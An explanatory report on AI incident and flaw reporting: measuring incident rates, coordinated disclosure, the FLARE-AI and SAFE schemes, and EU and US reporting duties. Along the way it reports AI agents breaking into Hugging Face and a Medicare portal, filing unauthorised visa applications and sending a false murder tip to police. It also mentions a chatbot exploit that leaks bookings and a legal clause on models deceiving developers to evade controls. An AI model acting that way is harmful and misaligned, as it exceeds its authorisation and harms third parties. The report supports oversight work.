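Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that a doubling of reports could mean that systems fail more often, that reporting or detection has improved, or that people use AI twice as much. Anthropic's disclosures illustrate the effect of detection. The company began in July by reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests, then extended the search to other tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, and then looked for less serious cases. With each wider search, the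 number of known incidents would have risen even if its models had behaved no worse.

Incident counts can also be confusing because they depend on the unit used. The visa applications could count as one incident, two batches or 20 submissions. Mitiga's co-founder counts more than 80 unauthorised agent actions, compared with the roughly 30 accounts that developers disclosed, and some of that gap may come from how he divides up the cases.

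According to Santoro, incident rates are easiest to calculate for self-driving cars, because regulators can learn both the number of crashes and the miles driven. For hiring software, he cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems, but calculating a rate of discrimination would require the number of individual decisions that AI influenced, which employers don't have to disclose.

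In medicine there are several possible denominators, and they give very different rates. Suppose a hospital records 12 cases of harm in a year in which AI was involved:

| Denominator | Number in the year | Harm per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every output of an AI system, seen or unseen | 600,000 | 0.02 |
| Every decision in which a clinician responded to an AI recommendation | 40,000 | 0.3 |
| Every patient encounter with an AI system active | 10,000 | 1.2 |

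The first is easy to manipulate. If a software update doubled the number of scores calculated in the background, the rate would halve without making patients any safer. The last is the easiest to estimate from existing data, but it counts encounters in which AI did almost nothing. The middle one seems the most informative. Santoro thinks hospitals could measure it with better logging, although most electronic records don't yet flag these decisions.

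He also wants rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care. Suppose 36,000 of the 40,000 decisions were about one group of patients and 4,000 were about another, with six cases of harm in each group. The overall rate would be 0.3 per 1,000, but the rate would be about 0.17 in the first group and 1.5 in the second. These rates alone don't show that AI caused the harm. That would require a comparison with similar patients whose doctors worked without AI.

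Attempts to estimate exposure are at an early stage. AIID is working with the research group MIT FutureTech and the nonprofit Arcadia Impact on a project that Santoro advises. They want to sort types of incident into phases, from rare through rapidly expanding to endemic, by estimating how often harm occurs and how widely people use the systems. This may be more realistic than calculating exact rates, because a rough estimate can be enough to tell a rare problem from a spreading one.

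Developers can calculate incident rates for their own tests because they know how many they ran. Lebanon24 reports that one unnamed laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations. This figure comes third-hand from the sponsored article, so it needs some caution. If it is correct, the rate is about 4 per 100,000, with a wide 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 9.3 because there were only six cases. The rate also depends on which evaluations are counted. If an incident required internet access and only a tenth of the evaluations had it, the rate among those would be about 43 per 100,000.

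## How a flaw report reaches everyone who needs it

An incident record helps people who read it after the harm has happened. Someone who finds a flaw before it causes harm may be able to prevent that harm, but only by telling whoever can fix it, which may include several companies that don't know they have the same flaw.

Suppose a researcher, Ines Duarte, is testing a chatbot that Harbourside made for Northfirth Ferries. She finds that phrasing a question a certain way sometimes makes it reveal another passenger's booking, in this case that of a friend who agreed to help. The same question works on chatbots from two of Harbourside's rivals, Tidewell and Corran.

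### The steps of coordinated disclosure

Software security specialists have a procedure for cases like this, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), which the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has run for many years. According to *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, the people involved keep asking what they should do about the vulnerability, who else needs to know, and when, until there is nothing more to do and nobody else to tell.

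In Duarte's case the steps would be:

1. Discovery. Duarte asks each chatbot the question 100 times and gets her friend's booking about 12 times. She notes the wording, the date and the version of each chatbot.
2. Private report. She tells the makers what happens, how to reproduce it and when she hopes to publish.
3. Triage. Each maker checks that the report is correct and not already known, then decides how urgent it is compared with the other reports waiting.
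4. Notice to other affected parties. Somebody tells the other people who can do something about the flaw. Northfirth, for example, could switch off booking searches until a fix arrives.
5. Agreed delay. The makers write and test their fixes while everyone involved keeps the flaw secret.
6. Publication. Duarte and the makers describe the flaw and the fix, ideally all on the same day. Customers who run their own copies then have to install the fix.

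Under the division of labour in CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the reporter sends the report and later confirms that the fix works.

That is harder with AI than with most software. Longpre and colleagues point out that there is no clear boundary between a model that is exploitable and one that is not, and that a company can change an online model without users seeing a new version number. If Duarte repeats her question 50 times after the repair and sees no leak, the true leak rate could still be almost 6% (the upper 95% confidence limit). She would need about 300 attempts without a leak to be confident the rate was below 1%.

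The length of the delay is a compromise. Flaws that are complicated or involve many companies take longer to fix, but CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as the delay and the number of parties grow. If each organisation independently had a 2% chance of leaking the flaw, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6% with three organisations and 22% with twelve. Somebody else may also find the flaw in the meantime.

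OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a two-month effort to deal with two critical vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The security firm Calif had found a critical flaw using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, independently found and reported both vulnerabilities. PHP's volunteers and staff led the repair, while companies including Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, helped prepare protections before the vulnerabilities were made public. OpenAI has since used the experience to develop a five-stage plan for handling flaws that AI finds. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that, under this plan, the maintainers of the affected software decide who learns of a flaw first.

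### What a coordinator does

Duarte could probably report the flaw to three companies by herself. If there were twelve, or if one ignored her, she might want a coordinator, an organisation that passes information between the person who found the flaw, the makers and anyone else affected.

CERT/CC forwards a report to the makers of the affected products as soon as practical and withholds the reporter's name if asked. The makers check the details in VINCE, CERT/CC's online case system, and can negotiate the publication date. CERT/CC may also give advance notice to outside experts, to makers whose products are not affected, and to operators of critical infrastructure it believes is at risk. It tries to ensure each eligible vulnerability gets a CVE number, a public identifier that lets everyone refer to the same problem.

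By default, CERT/CC discloses a flaw to the public 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix exists. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows earlier publication if attackers are already using the flaw, and later publication if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. CERT/CC considers 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation, but it has found that without responsible disclosure, researchers often feel they have to publish on their own.

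The policy was written for software and doesn't mention AI models. A maker might add a filter to a chatbot within 45 days but need longer to retrain the underlying model, which seems like a reasonable ground for an extension. CERT/CC can also decline a case, depending on how serious the flaw is and whether a coordinator would help, so a reporter can't count on having one.

### Where AI flaw reports get stuck

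AI researchers have been slow to use this machinery. In March 2025 Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, called on developers to invest in it, on behalf of 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields. Besides comparing 12 reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. They identified five problems:

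- Researchers can't find the right channel, or don't know what will happen to a report once they send it. Many had not heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's forms, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. Only 3 of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, and 9 have a route to making a report public.
- The systems accept different things and use incompatible categories. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, for instance, but its vulnerability programme accepts only three of them.
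- The forms ask for different information and often omit what engineers need.
- Reports rarely travel beyond the first recipient. Eight of the 12 systems have a process for coordinating with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.
- Reporters get little guidance on material that is illegal even to possess, such as sexual images of children. Only the AI Incident Database's form offered any.

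The number of fields ranges from 7 to 53. This selection from the survey also includes FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre and colleagues built in response:

| Form | Compulsory fields | All fields | Kinds of information covered | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | 11 | No |
| Google | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 | No |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | 10 | Yes |
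| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | 13 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | 19 | No |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 | Yes |

OpenAI's form asks for more kinds of information with 7 fields than the AI Incident Database's does with 19, though the database's editors work out some details after a report arrives. The survey also counted only what a form explicitly requests, so it may miss details that a careful reporter adds in a free-text box.

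### Short forms and complete ones

Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that long forms would discourage people from reporting. Developers and other recipients wanted more detail, because they have to reproduce a problem before they can repair it. Both were probably right, since what matters is

usable reports = people who find a flaw × share who report it × share of reports with enough detail.

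Suppose 100 people find flaws. With a short reporting form, 60 of them report and 40% of the reports are usable, which gives 24 usable reports. With a long form, only 20 report but 90% of the reports are usable, which gives 18. The short form produces six more usable reports, but recipients also have to read 36 unusable ones instead of 2, so a small team might prefer the long form.

A form with a short required part and a long optional part could improve on both. If the 20 patient people fill in everything and the other 40 fill in only the minimum, the recipients get 18 + 16 = 34 usable reports. This assumes the optional questions don't put anyone off.

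An engineer needs to know the model's version, how the reporter reached it (through the developer's website, an API or another company's product) and sometimes the country, because the law may differ. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Recipients also want to know whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, because that affects its urgency, but only CERT/CC and Google ask.

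### One report for many recipients

FLARE-AI accepts flaws, vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents alike, so the reporter doesn't need to know which word applies. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could somebody with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The first two answers determine which of four kinds of report the person fills in. For example, if a flaw has caused no harm but an attacker could use it, the person fills in a vulnerability report, which includes a question about what access the attacker would need. The form leaves out that question if the flaw is only that a chatbot gives wrong sailing times.

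The six core fields are a reporter identifier, the AI system, the time, and the flaw's type, description and impact. Contact details are optional but encouraged, so that recipients can ask questions. Reporters can complete up to 30 fields, including how to reproduce the flaw and how often it occurs.

The result is a machine-readable report, in which every fact has a fixed label that software can recognise. Duarte's might contain:

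- Systems: Harbourside Booking Assistant 4.2, Tidewell Concierge 7, Corran Desk 2.1
- Harm so far: no
- Malicious use possible: yes
- Description: chatbot sometimes reveals another passenger's booking
- Impact: loss of privacy
- Frequency: about 12 in 100 attempts on each system
- Plans to publish: yes, in 45 days

FLARE-AI uses a format called JSON-LD, which can link an entry to other information, such as the developer's page for that version of the model. A database could use the links to collect every report about the same model. The software can convert reports into the formats of other organisations, including CERT/CC and AVID. It also proposes recipients based on the system names, but the reporter chooses who gets the report.

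### The same flaw by both routes

Without FLARE-AI, Duarte has to contact the three makers separately. If their forms were like Anthropic's, Google's and the one on OpenAI's Bugcrowd page, she would face 17 or 18 required fields and up to 39 fields in total. That is manageable, but *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

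Harbourside reproduces the leak and fixes it in three weeks. Tidewell replies that its form is only for break-ins and gives her another address, where her message is still waiting for an answer. Corran's form has no field for how often the flaw occurs, so an engineer tries the question ten times, sees no leak and closes the case. At a leak rate of 12%, ten tries would produce no leak about 28% of the time, even with the flaw unfixed.

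Harbourside, which doesn't know about the other two, publishes an account of its repair. Anyone who reads it can try the same question on Tidewell's and Corran's chatbots.

With FLARE-AI, Duarte fills in one form. The software suggests sending it to the three makers, and also to CERT/CC and AVID. She removes AVID for now because it is a public database. All three makers get the same version numbers, leak rate and proposed date. Corran's engineer can tell from the leak rate that ten attempts are too few. CERT/CC can see that three companies are involved and ask Harbourside to wait for the others.

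The form can't make Corran repair its chatbot, and it covers only the systems that Duarte names. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* warns that dozens of products built on the same technology could share one model's flaw. If a fourth company has built its chatbot on Harbourside's model, it will hear in time only if Harbourside or a coordinator passes on the warning.

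### Why FLARE-AI keeps no central copy

A database of unfixed flaws in many companies' models would be an obvious target for thieves, so FLARE-AI stores nothing by default. Duarte can create her report and download it without sending it to anyone or giving her name. This also leaves her in control, since FLARE-AI has no copy to publish.

Even if the system that distributes reports stores nothing, each recipient keeps a copy, and easier distribution probably means more copies. Storing nothing also makes it harder to notice that five people have reported the same flaw, or that one company never answers. Some of the security researchers expected many near-identical reports and suggested software to detect them, which would need earlier reports for comparison. Longpre and colleagues also describe ways for recipients to retrieve reports and send progress updates to reporters, but they don't say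 who would keep the records this would probably require.

Child sexual abuse material needs a separate path because possessing it can be a crime whatever the motive. A researcher who attached an image as evidence could break the law, as could every organisation that received the report. FLARE-AI stops the ordinary form in such cases and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities. The child-safety experts mentioned specialist bodies, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain.

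They also recommended letting the reporter send a second report that names the model and the type of risk but contains no prompts, images or detailed description. This seems useful, because otherwise the developer may not learn that its safeguard failed. At the experts' suggestion, warnings appear under several categories of harm, including harm to children and human rights, since reporters may not choose the one marked "sexualization".

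### How far it has got

Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and Longpre and colleagues leave both questions to future research. Their evidence so far comes from sessions in which security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. The team fixed the confusing terms and missing "unknown" options that these sessions exposed. However, people who test a form at its designers' request may be more patient than people who come across it alone. A better test would give two groups of researchers the same known flaws, have one group use FLARE-AI and the other the separate forms, and compare how many affected companies received the reports and how soon they made repairs.

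The consultation also has gaps. Most of the organisations were North American or European, and 14 of the 49 experts were academics at six American universities. Longpre and colleagues concede that large companies will find it easier than small ones to connect their systems to machine-readable reports.

FLARE-AI can't be used to meet a legal duty to report. It doesn't prepare submissions for particular regulators, such as the EU's AI Office, although some recipients can forward reports to the authorities through their own channels.

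Zhu and colleagues described their tool, launched on 1 July 2026, as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations while they worked on connections to others. Until more recipients join, somebody like Duarte may still have to send the downloaded report to some of the makers herself. She would save time on writing but not on finding the right address, though the site lists 15 reporting systems and explains when to use each. Several of the paper's authors work for potential recipients, including CERT/CC, Google and Hugging Face, which may help with adoption.

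A month after the launch, a much larger group of companies proposed a different scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Participants in the Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 120 member organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, published the draft on 4 August. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes SAFE as a way for organisations to learn confidentially from AI security incidents. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* reports that it also covers near misses. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), participating companies would have to disclose certain mishaps involving AI agents and keep detailed records of them.

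SAFE and FLARE-AI overlap less than their aims suggest. SAFE is mainly for companies to tell one another what happened when their agents did something wrong or nearly did. Those companies hold logs that outsiders cannot see, so SAFE better suits a company's account of why its own agent broke into a server. FLARE-AI lets anyone report a flaw in any system, even if the flaw has not yet caused trouble, so it better suits an outsider's report about a leaking chatbot.

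The greater risk is probably that each scheme settles on its own format. The OECD already has its framework of 29 criteria, and the International Organization for Standardization is working on a standard for reporting AI incidents. FLARE-AI's converters can translate labels between formats, but they can't supply facts that the original form had no field for. If a SAFE report left out the model's version, an engineer who received the converted report would still have to write back and ask for it.

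## Duties to report, legal liability and protection for those who report

FLARE-AI and SAFE are voluntary, so a company can choose not to report a failure. The European Union and California now require some reports by law, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. Under all of these schemes, a frank report can help other companies avoid a failure, but it can also help somebody sue the company that wrote it.

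### Seven design choices

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) breaks the design of a reporting system into seven choices. It compares systems from nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The last two columns show what such systems usually look like, depending on their goal.

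| Choice | Options | Usual form for learning | Usual form for accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Prevent a repeat | Correct or punish whoever was responsible |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, employees, governments | Employees or companies, to an agency that cannot punish them | Companies or the public, to a regulator |
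| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Any | Any |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure of people to the hazard, near miss, harm | All stages | Mostly serious harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for companies |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential or anonymous | Open or confidential for companies |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Sharing of lessons | Audits and penalties |

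The goal largely determines the other choices. If the office that receives Harbourside's reports can also fine Harbourside, the company has little reason to volunteer anything. Wei and Heim found that few systems combine the two goals, and they suggest that a government wanting both may need two systems.

Mandates have worked fairly well for serious harm. Device manufacturers, which are required to report, submit about 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's main database. Wei and Heim also cite a study of state laws that made companies report data breaches to the attorney general. These laws reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches in which thieves also took the key. Complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

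Voluntary systems collect reports that mandatory ones miss, particularly reports of near misses. In one hospital study, 82% of the reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. The people who know about a problem may also have little contact with the company that has the legal duty to report it. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers with a faulty product had complained to the shop or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency. Northfirth's passengers would likewise complain to Northfirth, and a law that applied only to the developer of the underlying model might never cover those complaints.

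Adding more systems can make reporting more complicated, though. In the United States, 22 federal agencies administer at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of which duplicate others. The Coast Guard's National Response Center offers a simpler model. It takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each one to the right agency.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

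Aviation's confidential reporting system is the one people most often want AI to copy. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can report it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the pilot's identity before sharing the report, and the FAA, with some exceptions, cannot use it to punish anyone. Pilots have less reason to distrust NASA because it doesn't regulate airlines. The FAA also involved the industry early in the design. ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975, or over 40,000 a year, and they have revealed hazards that no other source had.

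The railways copied this and largely failed. Their system also promised confidentiality and sent its reports to NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Companies therefore need to believe that they will benefit from taking part, as well as trust the recipient.

Wei and Heim doubt that AI meets several of the conditions that helped aviation:

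- AI developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data.
- Aviation incidents happen within one industry, whereas the same AI model can cause harm in a hospital, a bank and a ferry company.
- Labour unions help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, and the AI industry has almost none.
- The FAA works very closely with airlines. A similar relationship with AI developers might lead the regulator to serve the companies' interests.

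Anonymity would also be harder to provide than in aviation, where a pilot's report is one of tens of thousands a year, because only a few companies build the most capable models. Removing Anthropic's name from a report about an agent that filed 20 visa applications would have done little to hide the company's identity. Having so few companies does make it easier to get them all to join. Six, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits.

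### The duties in December 2026

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Developers of the most powerful models | "Serious incident" | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU, high-risk systems (postponed in practice) | Providers of the systems | Serious incident probably linked to the system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The market regulator in the country where it happened |
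| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; police or another public safety authority for the 24-hour reports |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state agency |
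| US federal practices | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Control incident or near miss | None, because they are voluntary | Centres at NIST and the NSA |

Frontier models are the largest and most capable AI models. Fischer and Presta write that Illinois will also have a 72-hour deadline and will use essentially the same definition as California.

The two European duties are in Articles 55 and 73 of the EU's AI Act. Article 55 covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and is in force. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the amending law known as the Omnibus has postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter from those duties, so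 its formal start date is somewhat open to dispute. But because it binds only providers of high-risk systems, it will probably produce few reports before the new dates. Under Article 73, a company can send an incomplete first report and add to it later.

California's definition covers four kinds of event:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
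- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk means, roughly, a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. California keeps the reports out of its public records, but the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. Other developers and researchers will see totals but may not learn what went wrong.

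The federal process is much less settled. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces this first "action" to the Anthropic model's visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But according to Fischer and Presta, no federal law clearly requires companies to report such cases, so it is unclear what penalty a company would face for not reporting one.

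According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the task force held its first formal meeting and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for developers to tell the government about incidents. The next day, 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, these say companies should meet any existing legal duty to report cyber incidents to CISA, share information about control incidents and near misses with the centres at NIST and the NSA, and tell the public what they can as early as feasible.

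CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that Michael was still working on national reporting standards in mid-November. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), citing Semafor, reports that on 3 December the task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of the still non-binding White House accord, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

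Congress has not filled the gap either. The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333), dated 18 June 2026, would create a voluntary NIST programme for reporting AI flaws, with common definitions and a national database, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. The committee approved the bill 29–0 that summer, but the full House does not appear to have voted on it.

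Two other bills have made less progress. A single Republican introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). The same committee has the FRONTIER Act, which would require frontier developers to report safety incidents. According to the office of one of its authors, the federal government would take over regulation of the matters covered by the California, New York and Illinois safety laws under this bill (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

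### The Hugging Face breach under these rules

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the California law did not lead to a mandatory report. State officials said the breach had not met the law's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The provisions on stolen weights and loss of control did not apply because the breach did not kill or injure anyone, nor did it come close to a catastrophe. The provision on deception might have applied, but only if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself and shown a materially greater catastrophic risk.

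New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, and a 72-hour deadline applies only to events that meet the states' definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office, although the definition of a serious incident arguably didn't require it to. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Europe's vaguer rule therefore led to more official scrutiny than California's precise one, but only because OpenAI chose to report. Vague rules can also help companies avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers denied that defects existed or affected safety when federal requirements about safety defects were unclear. One manufacturer later recalled its vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified.

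Even a complete report to the AI Office might not have helped other developers much. GovAI points out that the EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with the rest of the industry. OpenAI did let outside researchers investigate, but the investigation's limited scope left important questions open.

### Event, detection and notice

The false murder tip that an Anthropic model sent to a Philadelphia police website has three dates that people can easily run together:

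- Event: the model submitted the tip on 18 July 2026.
- Detection: Anthropic found it in late September, 72 days later.
- Notice: Anthropic told the police in early October.

The police complained of a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the tip. For almost all of that time, Anthropic hadn't noticed it.

This matters because reporting deadlines generally run from discovery. A group of experts advising California's governor wants to cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours, according to Head Topics' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If a law like California's had covered the false tip, the 15-day deadline would have allowed notice up to 87 days after the event, and the 48-hour deadline up to 74. A deadline that starts at discovery may also give companies a small reason not to check their logs. To ensure earlier notice, the law would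 have to require those checks.

A shorter deadline would help more when the company already knows about the incident. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but waited a month to tell the government. It then sent the notice to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of finishing its investigation first. Companies could avoid such delays by sending an incomplete first report, as Article 73 allows.

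Telling a regulator is also different from telling the victim. A report to California's Office of Emergency Services would not by itself have reached a detective in Philadelphia. The federal practices treat notifying the government and contacting affected parties as separate steps.

### Why companies avoid written records

McGregor blames lawsuits for companies' reluctance to record failures. The threat of lawsuits is growing because courts have begun to treat software more like other products. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits awaited the outcome.

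A company that considers only money may find it cheaper to break a reporting law. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Suppose Harbourside is subject to that law and has a reportable incident that the state has a 10% chance of discovering without a report. The expected penalty for hiding it is at most $100,000. If reporting the incident would raise the chance of losing a $50 million lawsuit by two percentage points, the expected cost of reporting is $1 million. Even if the state were certain to find out, Harbourside would at best break even by reporting.

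Reputation and the risk that an employee will talk also affect the decision. Still, Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms that fear litigation may keep fewer records. A reporting law then produces less information, because the company can truthfully report that it doesn't know what happened.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This would probably make the company's own products safer, but it would do little for other companies, which would see neither the incidents nor the reasoning behind the new requirements. It might also make the facts harder to find for people the products had injured.

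Existing criminal law puts less pressure on developers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta note that it is hard to identify such a person when an AI system acts by itself.

### Security first, or every kind of harm

McGregor advises governments to collect AI security incidents first. Governments have shared information about software vulnerabilities for decades, and companies generally accept that this benefits everyone. Collecting evidence of harm is politically harder because it can increase the liabilities of powerful firms. He points out that the US consumer safety agency fought hard for its authority to publish data on dangerous products, and still has to defend it. A government could hire staff and set up procedures for security incidents, clearly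 label them as security incidents, and broaden the collection later.

This seems a sensible first step, but a collection limited to security incidents would miss many other harms, such as a wrongful arrest after a mistaken face match or a companion chatbot that allegedly encouraged a teenager to kill himself. Such cases also call for different information. An engineer can often patch a security weakness, whereas a discriminatory hiring system may show no sign of trouble until somebody compares thousands of decisions.

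The laws also leave out many systems. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that New York's law identifies frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. An agent built on a smaller model can still browse the web, control a computer and handle a company's accounts. Matias and Zhang would judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. They also want reports from companies throughout the supply chain, because the developer of a model with public weights can't see what happens on other people's computers.

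These proposals would apply to far more companies, many of them small. Northfirth has no safety department and would need much longer than OpenAI to fill in a form with 53 fields. A government could instead require detailed reports only from the largest developers and give everyone else a short voluntary form.

### GovAI's proposals and the objections

GovAI, a research organisation that works on AI policy, made seven recommendations in September 2026:

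1. Make companies report near misses as well as incidents.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent that took it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports.
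7. Require a plan to fix each failure, check that the company carries it out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The Hugging Face breach happened during testing and killed nobody, so the first two changes would do most to bring similar cases under the law. Requiring companies to preserve data should also discourage them from keeping fewer records, although rules about logs can't force an engineer to write a candid explanation. California's expert group wants some of the same changes. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists wider incident reporting and independent testing among the group's proposals.

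In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that broad reporting mandates would burden developers, collect information nobody needs and expose companies to litigation. He would limit reporting to critical incidents involving specific capabilities.

His worry about useless reports is reasonable. Wei and Heim give one estimate of up to 300 medical near misses for every harmful event. If AI were similar, developers with 20 harmful incidents a year might have up to 6,000 near misses. Reading those reports at two hours each would take about seven full-time employees, not counting any investigation. A national government could afford that, but the important reports could easily get lost among the others. A clear threshold would help, such as requiring a report only when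 an agent has got past a control meant to stop it.

Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, disputes the point about litigation. She told Bloomberg Government that a company that takes part in safety monitoring and acts on what it learns can show a court that it behaved responsibly. This defense would not help a company that reported a flaw and then ignored it, because the report would be strong evidence for the plaintiff.

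She would require reports of deaths, disruption to critical infrastructure and similar events but leave near misses voluntary, while GovAI would make near misses mandatory too. GovAI has the better case for the few companies with the most capable agents, because outsiders usually cannot see a near miss inside a laboratory and companies choose which ones to publish. In a September letter, ten members of the House of Representatives also warned against relying on "self-selected public reporting", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They noted that OpenAI had been unaware of the Hugging Face breach for about a week. For the thousands of businesses that only use AI, voluntary reports are probably enough.

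### Two kinds of safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects those who test or report in good faith from penalties. The term covers both outsiders who look for flaws and companies that admit to them, but the reasons for protecting each are quite different.

Ines Duarte, who got three chatbots to reveal a friend's booking, is an outsider. Harbourside could close her account for breaking its terms of use, sue her, or accuse her of exceeding her authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A safe harbour from Harbourside would be a promise not to do any of this if she avoided unnecessary harm, looked at no more data than she needed and reported the flaw privately. The promise would not bind Tidewell or Corran, whose chatbots she also tested, or a prosecutor. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research,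 but that policy doesn't stop private lawsuits and may not protect someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias or bad medical advice. A law could protect testers in all of these cases.

Protecting Duarte does little harm to the public, because she didn't create the flaw. The main risk is that a thief will claim to be a researcher, so promises of protection usually limit what testers may do.

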